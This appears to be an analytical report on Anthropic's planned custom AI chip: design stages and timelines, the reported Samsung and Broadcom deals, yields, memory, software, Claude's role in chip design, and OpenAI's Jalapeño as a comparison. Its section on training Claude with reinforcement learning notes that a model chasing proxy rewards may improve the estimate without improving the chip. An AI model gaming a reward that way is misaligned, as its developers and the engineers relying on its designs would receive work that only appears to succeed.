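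The designers can protect themselves by leaving some flexibility in the hardware. Zhang and colleagues designed each of their two chips so that it could also do the other's job. When they changed the models and workloads in their simulations and reassigned the chips, the hardware still cost 11% to 43% less than the alternatives. However, they tested only changes that kept the familiar pattern of prefill and decode. Anthropic could also use ageing chips to run older or smaller Claude models, as long as there was still enough demand for those models.

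## From specification to working chips

The longer a chip takes to develop, the more Claude is likely to change before the chip is ready. A design goes through about ten stages, several of which overlap. Chip companies rarely publish how long each stage takes, so the times in the table are rough estimates for a large accelerator on a leading-edge manufacturing process.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Usual time | How failure shows |
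|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Expected workload, limits on power and cost | Specification, performance model | 4–8 months | Simulated chip is too slow or too expensive |
| Logic design | Specification | Code describing every circuit | 6–12 months | Circuits are too large or don't work together |
| Verification | Code, specification | Corrected code, record of tests | 9–15 months, mostly alongside logic design | Simulation gives a wrong result, or a fault survives into the chip |
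| Physical layout | Code, foundry's rules | Drawing of every transistor and wire | 6–10 months, partly alongside verification | Signals arrive late, or parts overheat |
| Tape-out | Checked layout | Final files for the foundry | 2–4 weeks | A last check finds a broken rule |
| Manufacture | Final files, blank wafers | Wafers of finished silicon | 4–5 months | Too many pieces don't work |
| Packaging | Working silicon, memory | Complete accelerators | 1–2 months | Connections break, or packages warp |
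| First tests | First accelerators, test boards | List of faults, decision to fix or mass-produce | 3–6 months | Chip won't start, crashes or runs slowly |
| Software | Specification, later the chips | Compiler, kernels, fault-finding tools | 2 years or more, alongside the other stages | Slow or wrong answers from sound hardware |
| Installation | Accelerators, racks, power, networks | Usable capacity | 1–3 months per site | Links fail, or machines crash under full load |

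Architects test their choices of memory, number formats and links on software that simulates the planned chip, where mistakes are easy to correct. Logic designers then write code that describes circuits operating all at once, rather than a list of steps as in an ordinary program. Other software converts this code into a network of logic gates.

Verification takes so long because engineers can't try every case. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, so they can test all of them. If the circuit also adds the product to a 32-bit running total, the number of possible inputs rises to about 281 trillion. Testing them all at a million a second would take nearly nine years, and a whole accelerator has far more possible states. Engineers therefore test cases likely to cause trouble, add random ones, and prove some properties mathematically. Anthropic also uses Claude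 to help with its chip engineering.

In physical layout, engineers decide where every circuit and wire goes. Distance matters because a signal has to arrive before the chip's clock ticks again. At a billion ticks a second, the signal has one nanosecond. If a path takes 1.1 nanoseconds, the engineers have to shorten it or slow the clock by about 9%. Fixing one path often lengthens another, so they repeat the work many times.

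After tape-out, the foundry turns the files into masks, the patterned plates through which it projects light to build the chip layer by layer. When the first chips come back, engineers look for faults that simulation missed. They can work around some in software, but fixing others means changing the layout, paying for new masks and waiting for new wafers, which adds roughly six to nine months.

### When Anthropic's chip could arrive

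Anthropic had no detailed design in early July 2026, so July is a reasonable starting point. The design stages overlap and together probably take 15 to 24 months. The dates below are estimates based on the length of each stage, and Anthropic has not published its own dates.

| Milestone | Months from July 2026 | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | 15–24 | October 2027 to July 2028 |
| First packaged chips | 20–31 | March 2028 to February 2029 |
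| First tests complete | 23–37 | June 2028 to August 2029 |
| First large batch in service | 29–47 | December 2028 to June 2030 |
| The same, after one revision | 35–56 | June 2029 to March 2031 |

Anthropic could save several months by ordering the large batch before it finishes testing, but it would risk paying for thousands of faulty chips. It could also save time by using circuits a design partner has already proved in other chips. OpenAI brought in Broadcom in 2024 to design its chip and unveiled the chip in June 2026, according to The Information, so the early end of the range is plausible with an experienced partner. The estimates assume wafers, memory and packaging are available when Anthropic needs them.

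### Who does the layout

A company can do its own layout and deal directly with a foundry, or hand its logic design to a design partner. Doing the layout in-house avoids paying the partner's profit and keeps the chip's details private. But it takes a large group of specialists, expensive design software, and separate contracts for manufacture, packaging, memory and testing. A team of 15 is too small to do this for a leading-edge accelerator.

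As Google's partner on its TPUs, for example, Broadcom turns Google's architecture into a layout and supplies the power management, packaging and SerDes (circuits that send data between chips at very high speed), according to Tom's Hardware.

Partners usually charge an engineering fee for the design work and then sell the finished chips at a markup. Broadcom's terms are not public. A partner may also control access to the foundry's capacity and own some of the circuits in the chip. Leaving such a partner between chip generations would be hard because Anthropic would have to replace those circuits and redo much of the layout.

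Anthropic has not named a design partner, but its job advertisements show it plans to use one. In early July it was talking to several chip design companies, according to a Yonhap News report cited in TrendForce's *Anthropic Reportedly Eyes Custom AI Chip* (2026). Three months later, HardverFokusz's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) reported that Broadcom was handling the design and implementation.

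Broadcom would be a natural choice, since it has made TPUs for years and already leases them to Anthropic. But it also works for Google and OpenAI, so Anthropic would have to trust it to keep competing designs separate.

### The Samsung talks

The Information reported on 2 July, citing three people with direct knowledge of the project, that Anthropic had begun early work on a chip and had talked with Samsung about manufacturing it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*, Anthropic had not decided what the chip would do, how powerful it would be or how it would fit into a server, and could still abandon it. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had nothing to add about Samsung.

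Much of the coverage says the chip would use Samsung's 2-nanometre process, but the source of this detail is unclear. Design And Reuse's *Samsung and Anthropic Discuss Collaboration on 2nm AI Chips and Advanced Packaging* includes a summary by the Korean outlet The Elec, which credits the detail to The Information. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in talks with Samsung to manufacture custom AI chip* (2026), published the same day as the original report, says that report did not specify a process. TrendForce credits the detail to Yonhap.

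In mid-July the Korean outlet NewsWorks went further, quoting an insider who said Samsung's foundry division had decided to make Anthropic's chips, according to *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026). NewsWorks also drew an inference from Anthropic's May funding round, in which Anthropic had named Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as infrastructure partners. Of the three, only Samsung has a foundry that makes chips other than memory. Wccftech had reason to be cautious about such speculation, because MediaTek had just denied a nearly identical rumour.

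Later in July, the Korean newspaper SEDaily reported that Samsung had signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic covering the design, manufacture and packaging of 2-nanometre chips, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Scales 2nm Capacity as Samsung Wins Major AI Chip Deal* (2026). Such a memorandum usually sets out what two companies intend to do and is seldom a binding order. When Anthropic publicly confirmed the project about a week later, it did not mention Samsung.

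The most detailed claims appeared in October. HardverFokusz described a chip that does 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, draws up to 1,300 watts and has 192 or 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The first production run would be about 200,000 chips. Design And Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* gave the same numbers four days later, so both articles probably come from one source. Neither Anthropic nor Samsung has confirmed the numbers.

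If the reported specification is right, Anthropic is not aiming for the fastest chip, since Google's Ironwood TPU, already on sale, is about 15% faster at 8-bit arithmetic. The chip would also use HBM3E memory, which memory makers are already replacing with HBM4. A modest chip could still make sense for decode, where arithmetic matters less and memory speed matters most, but the reports don't give the memory speed.

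A run of 200,000 chips would need about 260 megawatts, less than 2% of the capacity Anthropic should have in 2028. Design And Reuse calls this a low volume and suggests that Anthropic is testing whether the project is viable. The run could still pay for itself if the alternative is buying B200s at $32,000 each. On the earlier assumptions, even a chip that did half as much work as a B200 would break even at about 156,000 copies.

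### Samsung and TSMC at 2 nanometres

"2-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation and does not measure any part of the chip. In Samsung's version, the gate that switches a transistor on and off surrounds the channel that carries current, saving power by reducing leakage.

In the table, the dates of the first products come from TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*, and the details of Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, come from Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. TrendForce reported TSMC's wafer price and factory capacity, as well as Samsung's discount. The figure for TSMC's packaging capacity comes from Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC.

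| | Samsung | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 nm product | Early 2026 | Expected in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Reported price per wafer | $20,000 | About $30,000, rising above $33,000 in 2027 |
| Reported yield | From below 40% to 60% | Not published |
| Factory capacity | Taylor: trial production by end of 2026, mass production in 2027, goal of 50,000 wafers a month | Five plants, one at 20,000 wafers a month in May 2026; planned growth of 70% a year to 2028 |
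| Packaging | I-Cube, with Samsung's own memory | CoWoS, target of 125,000 wafers a month |

Samsung's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is the most disputed figure. Chosun Daily estimated it at 55–60% in November 2025, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Hits 55–60% 2nm Yields* (2025). SamMobile (2026) reported 55% in April, still below the 60% it treated as the threshold for mass production. Wccftech reported that the investment firm KeyBank estimated the yield at under 40%.

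A wafer holds about 65 large pieces of silicon, by Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's B200. At Samsung's price of $20,000 a wafer and a yield of 55%, each working piece costs about $560. At a 40% yield it costs $769, the same as a piece from TSMC at $30,000 a wafer and an assumed yield of 60%. Samsung's price advantage could therefore disappear if KeyBank is right. Even the best case would save Anthropic only a few hundred dollars on a chip that costs many thousands.

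Yields for a large accelerator are likely to be lower than these estimates, which probably describe phone chips, since Samsung's first 2-nanometre product was the Exynos 2600 phone processor. If 55% of 100-square-millimetre chips had no defects, and defects fell at random, fewer than 1% of 800-square-millimetre chips would have none, because each covers eight times the area. Real results are much better because defects cluster and designers add spare circuits to replace faulty ones. Designers can also divide the chip into smaller pieces. Still, a foundry's success with a phone chip is weak evidence of how it will do with an accelerator.

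Samsung's main attraction is that it has room for a new customer. TechInsights describes a shortage of leading-edge foundry capacity. *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that TSMC has sold its 2-nanometre capacity until 2028 or 2029, but it gives no direct source, so the dates are uncertain. Capacity for the older 3-nanometre process is also tight, according to SemiAnalysis, because Nvidia's newest GPUs and Google's TPUs both need it.

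The reported 200,000 chips would be a small order. With two large pieces in each chip and a yield of 55%, they would take about 11,000 wafers, less than a quarter of a month's production at Taylor's planned capacity. Samsung could probably fit the order in if the plant opens on time, although construction at Taylor has already stalled once, reportedly because of weak yields and a lack of customers. HardverFokusz reports that the chips would be made in South Korea, in which case the order would not depend on Taylor.

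Tesla's AI5 chip could give Anthropic useful evidence first. Zafar reported that a Samsung engineer said in July the chip had reached tape-out for 2-nanometre production at Taylor. According to SemiAnalysis, Tesla is also preparing the chip for TSMC. Anthropic could also protect itself by using two foundries, but each has its own layout rules, so Anthropic would have to pay for much of the physical design twice.

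TSMC is probably the safer manufacturer for a first chip, given Samsung's yields. Samsung has some experience with AI chips, since it makes an Nvidia inference chip on its older 4-nanometre process. Anthropic's choice may depend on which company will promise capacity to a customer with no record in hardware.

### Memory and packaging

Before a finished piece of silicon can be used for AI work, a packaging plant must join it to high-bandwidth memory. The usual method, 2.5D packaging, places the silicon and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer with thousands of very fine wires, which provide far more connections than an ordinary circuit board can. TSMC's CoWoS and Samsung's I-Cube are versions of this method.

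Every accelerator needs its full set of memory stacks. The reported Anthropic chip would probably have eight, so 200,000 chips would need 1.6 million. If suppliers delivered only 1.2 million, Anthropic could complete 150,000 accelerators, and the silicon for the other 50,000 would have to wait. Engineers can't easily substitute a different memory then, because the chip's layout fixes the connections. For example, HBM4 has twice as many data connections as HBM3E, so a chip designed for one can't use the other.

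Packaging mistakes also waste good parts. If a package contains two pieces of silicon and eight memory stacks, and each of the ten joins succeeds 99% of the time, only about 90% of the packages work. Each failure can cost the maker thousands of dollars' worth of memory.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory looks tight in late 2026. Only Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make it in large quantities, and TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2026) found that concern about memory supply grew in May. In October HardverFokusz reported that Samsung's newer HBM4E memory had passed Nvidia's qualification, so Nvidia, the largest buyer of accelerator memory, can compete for it. South Korea aims to double its memory production within five years, according to Fortune (2026), but much of that would come too late for Anthropic's first chip.

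TSMC is also short of packaging capacity. Zeng expects some of the CoWoS orders that TSMC can't handle to go to other companies, so a new customer has to reserve packaging long before its chip is ready.

Samsung can offer chip manufacturing, memory and packaging together. Design And Reuse listed a report in October that AMD's chief executive had visited Samsung to get high-bandwidth memory, and that Samsung wanted foundry orders in return. If Samsung does link memory supply to foundry orders, Anthropic's foundry order could help it get memory.

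Anthropic might also get memory through Broadcom. On 25 July, Samsung and Broadcom announced a pact on memory, manufacturing and packaging that they expect to exceed $200 billion by 2030 (Yang, *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push*). It includes HBM4 and HBM4E memory (Leong, 2026, *Samsung Wins $200 Billion Broadcom Contract For 2nm AI Chips*). The pact makes the October reports of a Broadcom design built by Samsung more plausible. But it is a memorandum of understanding, and Broadcom's other customers will want the same memory.

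### The software a new chip needs

A design partner may deliver a working chip that still runs Claude badly, since most of the software will probably be Anthropic's job.

The compiler decides where every piece of data goes and when to move it. Suppose a chip takes 10 microseconds to fetch a block of weights and 10 more to use it. If it does one after the other, each block takes 20 microseconds. If the compiler has the chip fetch the next block while it works on the current one, each block takes 10, and the same hardware runs twice as fast. To do this, the compiler must reserve on-chip memory for two blocks, and a poor choice elsewhere in the program may leave too little room.

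Engineers can start writing kernels, such as one that reads the key-value cache, on a simulator before the chip exists. But simulators are far too slow to run a full Claude model, so some problems appear only on real hardware.

The team also needs tools for finding faults. A profiler records what each part of the chip is doing, so engineers can see whether the arithmetic units are waiting for memory or for another chip. To trace a wrong answer, they can run the same input on a GPU and compare the outputs layer by layer to find where the results diverge. Rounding alone causes small differences, so engineers have to decide how large a difference counts as a fault.

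The hardest faults may appear after installation. A chip with a marginal circuit can return a wrong number without crashing, perhaps only when it is hot. If that happened once a year on each chip, 200,000 chips would produce about 550 wrong results a day. Operators need software that regularly tests each chip on calculations with known answers and takes failing chips out of service. Anthropic can develop much of this software with a small first batch while it continues to serve customers with its other accelerators.

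## Using Claude to design and check the chip

Much of the work before tape-out is writing and checking code, which Claude already does for software companies. The Information's November report on Anthropic's 15-person chip team included an estimate of how much time Claude could save.

Anthropic's own engineers estimate that Claude could make chip design faster than it is at Nvidia and AMD, but EconoTimes notes that they relied on estimates of how those companies work, not on measured times from similar projects. TMTPost's *Anthropic据报利用Claude模型辅助自研芯片设计* adds that Anthropic described the team's progress at recent investor meetings. Neither outlet gives the time saved in months or as a percentage, nor does Yicai's *Anthropic工程师发现Claude可缩短芯片设计时间* (2026). Both Chinese outlets write that the engineers "found" that Claude saves time, which is too strong, because Anthropic has not announced a finished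 design whose timing it could compare. Nvidia and AMD also design for many customers, so a chip for Claude alone might be quicker to design even without AI.

Anthropic was more cautious when it advertised for chip engineers in August. It wanted them to help the team learn "what Claude can genuinely accelerate". One sample project in the advertisement was to try Claude on reviewing hardware code, sorting through gaps in the tests or finding contradictions in a specification, and then report "honestly on what it did and did not do".

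### Training Claude to design chips

Anthropic is also training Claude to be better at this work. A July job listing, *Research Engineer, Chip Design RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), offers a salary of $500,000 to $850,000, well above the range for the chip engineers. The person hired would build environments for training Claude in writing hardware code, verification and physical layout.

A training environment consists of a task, the tools to attempt it and a program that grades the result. For example, Claude might get a circuit with a hidden fault and have to write a test that exposes it. The grader would run the test on the faulty circuit and on a correct copy, and reward Claude only if the faulty one failed and the correct one passed.

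Chip design software is slow, which makes this kind of training difficult. The advertisement therefore mentions "proxy rewards", quick measurements that stand in for the real goal. An environment could score a layout by its estimated wire length instead of waiting for the finished layout. But the model may learn to improve the estimate without improving the chip.

SiliconANGLE took the advertisement as a sign that Anthropic plans to automate some of its chip verification. That is plausible, but the job is on the team that trains Claude, not the chip team, and the advertisement does not mention Anthropic's own chip. The work would go into production training runs, so customers who design competing chips might also be able to use the skills Claude gains.

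### Proof and simulation

Simulation and formal verification work differently, although SiliconANGLE also described formal verification as simulating every combination of operating conditions. Simulation runs a software copy of the circuit on chosen inputs. It covers only a finite set of cases, so it can't guarantee that a design has no bugs, as *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) explains. Formal verification starts with a property, a precise statement of what the circuit must do. A tool then tries to prove mathematically that the property holds for every possible input, or to find an input that breaks it.

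Suppose a circuit removes the minus sign from a 32-bit whole number, turning −5 into 5. These numbers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest one has no positive counterpart. The usual way to change the sign, flipping every bit and adding one, leaves that number unchanged. The circuit is therefore wrong for one input in 4.3 billion, and a simulation with a million random inputs would have about one chance in 4,300 of finding the error. An experienced engineer would know to try the lowest number, but faults in a real chip often depend on combinations nobody thought of.

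A formal tool could instead check the property "the output is never negative". In binary, the first bit of a negative number is 1. The circuit doesn't change positive inputs or zero, so only a negative input could break the property. Flipping its bits changes the first bit to 0, and adding one changes it back to 1 only if the addition carries through all 31 other bits. For that to happen, those bits must all be 1 after the flip, so they must all be 0 in the input. The only such negative number is −2,147,483,648, which the tool reports as a counterexample. If the engineers then make the circuit return the largest positive number in this case, the same reasoning proves the property for all 4.3 billion inputs.

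The tool did not have to try those inputs one at a time, and the proof for a 64-bit version of the circuit would be hardly any longer.

Proofs become much harder when a circuit has memory, because its output then depends on earlier inputs as well as current ones. Engineers often limit a proof to one block of the chip or to a certain number of clock cycles, and simulate the rest. Anthropic's chip engineers would have to decide where formal proof is worth the effort and where to use simulation instead.

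A proof is also only as useful as the property it proves. A circuit that always outputs zero would satisfy the property "the output is never negative." A property can also be true only because the situation it describes never occurs. For example, a circuit that never finishes satisfies "whenever the circuit signals that it has finished, the answer is right." Engineers call this vacuity, and *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) treats it as a known threat.

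Language models can write properties from a specification, which saves experts a good deal of work, but the properties may be poor. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) lists references to the wrong signals and missing timing conditions among the common errors. The paper's agent looks up the relevant parts of the design, writes a property and revises it in up to three rounds, using feedback from a proof tool. That feedback can't show whether the property was worth proving. *AssertLLM2* (2026) warns that existing benchmarks can overrate models because they accept properties that are provable but trivial. A better check is to plant faults in the circuit and see whether the properties catch them.

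### Writing and testing hardware code

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested AI agents on a small version of Anthropic's task. Four agents designed hardware to run language models with up to about four billion weights. They could use the usual design and simulation tools, within limits on time and output. The researchers then ran each submitted design through tests the agent had not seen. The design had to exactly reproduce every output and every number in memory, including the key-value cache.

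In a separate task, each agent received a correct design and had to make it at least 5% faster while using at most 2% more of the FPGA's logic. Two of the agents used Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

| Agent | Built a correct design | Made a correct design faster |
|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 (OpenAI) | 61% | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 56% | 29% |
| Astra 6 (OpenAI) | 50% | 32% |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 48% | 48% |

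The agents had the most trouble with memory. Suppose the cache saves a result before the next part of the chip has accepted it. If that part is busy for a few clock ticks, the cache saves the result again, creating an extra entry. The current token is still correct, but a later one may not be. In a small example with this fault, the memory was wrong from the second step but the model's chosen token was wrong only from the sixth, so a short test of the output would miss the fault.

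Agents did much better when the tests showed them where memory first went wrong. On three of the tasks, they succeeded in 38% of attempts when they saw only output errors, 54% when the tests also reported that memory was wrong, and 77% when the tests identified the first wrong number in memory. Anthropic's engineers could therefore help Claude by building an exact software model of the chip and comparing each design with it. They would have to check that model carefully, because Claude would reproduce any mistakes in it.

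Even the accepted designs were not reliable. Wang and colleagues retested 69 of them with new text, delayed memory responses, resets and partly filled caches. Although 96% of the test runs were correct, 45 of the designs failed at least one run. They also planted 60 faults in other designs. The full set of tests caught 55, but the tests available to the agents caught only 6, so an agent that stops when its own tests pass can easily leave a serious fault behind.

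The agents also did better when they had a working accelerator to adapt. They succeeded in 48% to 79% of those attempts, depending on the model, but in only 26% to 40% when they built a full-size one without a starting design. Anthropic has no earlier chip to adapt, although a design partner could provide blocks it has already used elsewhere.

The benchmark's hardware is far simpler than a data-centre accelerator. The researchers' own design for the smallest complete model produced four tokens a second on an FPGA. But the agents were impressively fast, averaging 24 to 31 hours of running time for each accepted design, including time spent on failures.

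Agents can also write large numbers of tests. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper by employees of Verkor, describes the company's agent system, which produced 918,000 test cases for a single circuit that adds and subtracts. In 80 hours, the system also designed an accelerator that compresses the key-value cache and does the calculations that use it. During the design, it found that its circuit for computing exponentials was sometimes inaccurate, and replaced it.

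When testing that accelerator, however, Verkor had too few simulation servers to run all the layers of its chosen language model with more than 64 tokens of context, while customers may give Claude 100,000. The results from *AIChipBench* suggest that memory faults are easiest to miss in short runs. Verkor had also told the agents to leave out all error handling, which a data-centre chip needs.

### Arranging the layout

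*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a system that had already taken a simpler chip as far as a layout. It started from a 219-word description and took 12 hours to design a basic processor, about as fast as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. *ChipOmni* (2026) describes another agent that turned a written specification into the layout of a small chip with a processor, memory and connections for other devices. The agent had no human help after the start, and the layout passed the final checks before manufacture.

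That chip covers 5.4 square millimetres, compared with about 800 for each of the two main pieces of an Nvidia B200. On a large chip, signals travel farther, more parts have to share the space and heat is harder to remove. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 models on 353 layout tasks and found that the models were much better at understanding the concepts than at applying them with real design tools.

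Google's use of AI for layout goes back further and is more controversial. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) described a reinforcement-learning program that arranged a chip's large memory blocks. It placed them one at a time, received a score for estimated wire length and crowding, and improved with practice on many layouts. The researchers reported that it could match or beat human experts in under six hours and that Google had used it on a TPU. Salek was Google's head of silicon at the time, so he has probably seen both the method and the argument about it firsthand.

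In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method as closely as they could from what Google had published. They found that commercial software and simulated annealing often did better. Simulated annealing is an older technique that makes random changes and keeps mostly the helpful ones. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the design-software company Synopsys, also argued that the original paper left out details needed to reproduce it.

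Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the rebuilt program had not been trained on earlier layouts and had used far less computing power than Google's. The journal *Nature* investigated the original paper and left it in place, with an author addendum in September 2024. Google now calls the method AlphaChip and says it has used it on every TPU generation since 2020.

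This did not settle the dispute, because outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's private TPU designs. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers find it helpful, but much weaker evidence that it beats the best alternatives, which is what the critics dispute.

### Would a small team be faster or cheaper?

The 15 people on Anthropic's team are only some of those who will work on the chip. Krishna and colleagues estimate that designing a new chip costs more than $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. If Anthropic passes most of that work to partners, it still has to pay for it. Claude could make a partner's engineers more productive, but Anthropic would save money only if the partner then charged less.

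A small team also has limited time to check what Claude produces. Krishna and colleagues call human review the major bottleneck in their work, and their only remedy was to have people think through the main design limits before the agents started. Anthropic's engineers will also have to review their partners' work. OpenAI says it designed a chip in nine months with help from AI, which is encouraging, but it also had help from Broadcom.

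AI could still shorten the schedule. If Claude halved the 15 to 24 months that Anthropic probably needs to reach tape-out, the first large batch of chips would be in service after about 22 to 35 months instead of 29 to 47, roughly a quarter sooner. Claude could also help find faults in the first chips, but it can't shorten the time a factory takes to make them.

A missed fault that has to be fixed in the layout adds about six to nine months, which could cancel most of the 7.5 to 12 months saved. Krishna and colleagues estimate that new masks for a 2-nanometre chip would also cost more than $30 million. Anthropic therefore has good reason to put some of the time Claude saves into more verification.

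Claude may help with software sooner than with hardware. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had cut the work of preparing software for AMD's MI355X GPU from as much as 12 months to about three days (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). Claude wrote almost all the kernels. The three-day figure covers only prefill for one model, not everything Anthropic needs to serve customers on the chip, and AMD's GPU came with a working compiler. Still, writing kernels for Anthropic's own chip is a similar task, and engineers can correct mistakes in the kernels after the chip is in use.

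### AI that improves its own hardware

If Claude helps design a better chip, Anthropic can use the extra computing power to develop a better Claude, which can help with the next chip. Safety researchers worry about this feedback loop because it could speed up AI progress. Developers might then have less time to study each model before a more capable one replaces it.

For Anthropic's chip, this loop would be slow. Even if Claude could finish a design instantly, the stages after tape-out would take 14 to 23 months, and Anthropic will probably release several new models in that time. The reported first run of 200,000 chips would use less than 2% of Anthropic's expected 2028 power capacity, so even if they did twice as much work per watt as bought chips, they would add less than 2% to its computing power.

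Better software gives much faster feedback, because Anthropic can install a better kernel on thousands of existing chips at once. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish between AI that improves software, chip technology and chip production. They expect feedback through hardware to start more gradually than feedback through software alone, but think it could eventually become very fast. It could also continue after the easy software improvements run out. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which uses AI to design chips and aims for those chips to speed up AI in turn.

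*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025) argues that research depends on experiments and equipment as well as thought, so even a very large number of automated researchers would speed it up less than many people expect. The argument fits chip manufacturing well, since every new design has to wait for a factory to make it, but it applies less to kernels, which Claude can test within minutes on hardware Anthropic already has.

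## How other AI companies' chips have fared

Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and OpenAI designed AI chips for their own data centres before Anthropic began. Google put its first TPU to work within 15 months, but Tesla closed its Dojo project. OpenAI is the closest comparison for Anthropic because it also develops language models and had never made a chip. Its first chip, Jalapeño, is nearly ready for use.

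### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for inference, on 24 June 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the company designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into silicon and supplied the networking, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks. Fortune (2026) reported that TSMC manufactures the chip.

OpenAI's announcement describes the nine-month schedule that made headlines in two ways. The summary puts it "from design to production", but the main text ends it at tape-out. The main text must be right, because OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in August. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's talk at a chip conference, puts the start at the first logic code. The nine months therefore exclude the architecture work before that code and all the manufacturing, testing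 and installation after tape-out.

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article based partly on a visit to OpenAI's lab, dates the chip's tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team. Hiring probably began earlier, because Clive Chan, the team's second recruit, who is now at Anthropic, must have joined OpenAI around January 2024, 22 months before tape-out.

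Nine months before tape-out was February 2025. That month, TechCentral's *OpenAI readies its own silicon to challenge Nvidia* (2025) carried an agency report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI would finalise the design within a few months. Either the sources were too optimistic or OpenAI redid much of the design. In both cases, the team had done a good deal of work before the nine months began.

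OpenAI's first chips seem to have reached the lab around May 2026, since Shan and colleagues mention three months of testing by late August. They expect production to grow gradually during 2027, with most output near the end of the year. Counting from mid-2024, OpenAI will have taken about two and a half years to start using its chip if it meets its target, and nearly three and a half years to reach large volumes. At the same pace from July 2026, Anthropic would start using its chip around the end of 2028 and reach large volumes in late 2029.

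### Is Jalapeño running yet?

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip has run models in the lab since at least June, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public report of it serving customers. In August, OpenAI planned to start deploying it by the end of the year. The company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

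Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September that the company had shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that ended on 2 August, according to StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The shipments were probably test chips, because Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had only engineering samples.

OpenAI is also still arranging where to put the chips. It has discussed installing about 300 megawatts of them in a data centre that it will lease from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by SoftBank, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*. Shan and colleagues put the power supply for 128 chips and their host computers at about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 300 megawatts could power about 240,000 chips.

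OpenAI plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, enough for about a million chips at the same rate. In June, Tan called this a contractual commitment, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). But if most of the chips leave the factory near the end of 2027, many will probably start running in 2028. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reported that Tan wondered whether customers would install chips "on a timely basis".

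### What OpenAI has measured

In August, OpenAI published the first results for its Jalapeño chip in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It used InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, to compare Jalapeño with two of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the GB200 and the GB300, on three models with public weights. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000.

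OpenAI divided each chip's output by its power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the results by those ratings gives the output per chip, shown in the fourth column of the table.

| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's peak work per watt, relative to Nvidia's | Peak work per chip, relative to Nvidia's | Fastest output for one user, tokens per second |
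|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.11 | 1,459 against 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.83 | 700 against 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 694 against 182 |

On the two larger models, Jalapeño did less work per chip than the Nvidia GPU but used half the rated power. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI prioritised work per watt because it is short of electricity for its data centres, not money or floor space.

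The fourth column is also a rough measure of r, the relative work in the break-even formula. Tan said Jalapeño could run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. If he meant half the price per chip, a company would pay $16,000 for each of its own chips instead of $32,000 for a GPU. With r at 0.8, it would save $9,600 per chip and recover a $500 million design cost after about 52,000 chips, or about 5% of the roughly one million OpenAI plans for 2027. However, Tan sells these chips and didn't say which costs would be halved.

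The benchmark results are encouraging but incomplete. OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the runs in the lab and found that Jalapeño answered a set of mathematics problems about as accurately as Nvidia chips, but they didn't run the full benchmark. They had no results for long conversations with many turns, which put more strain on the key-value cache and the software around it. The models tested were also smaller than the largest ones on which Nvidia and AMD have published results.

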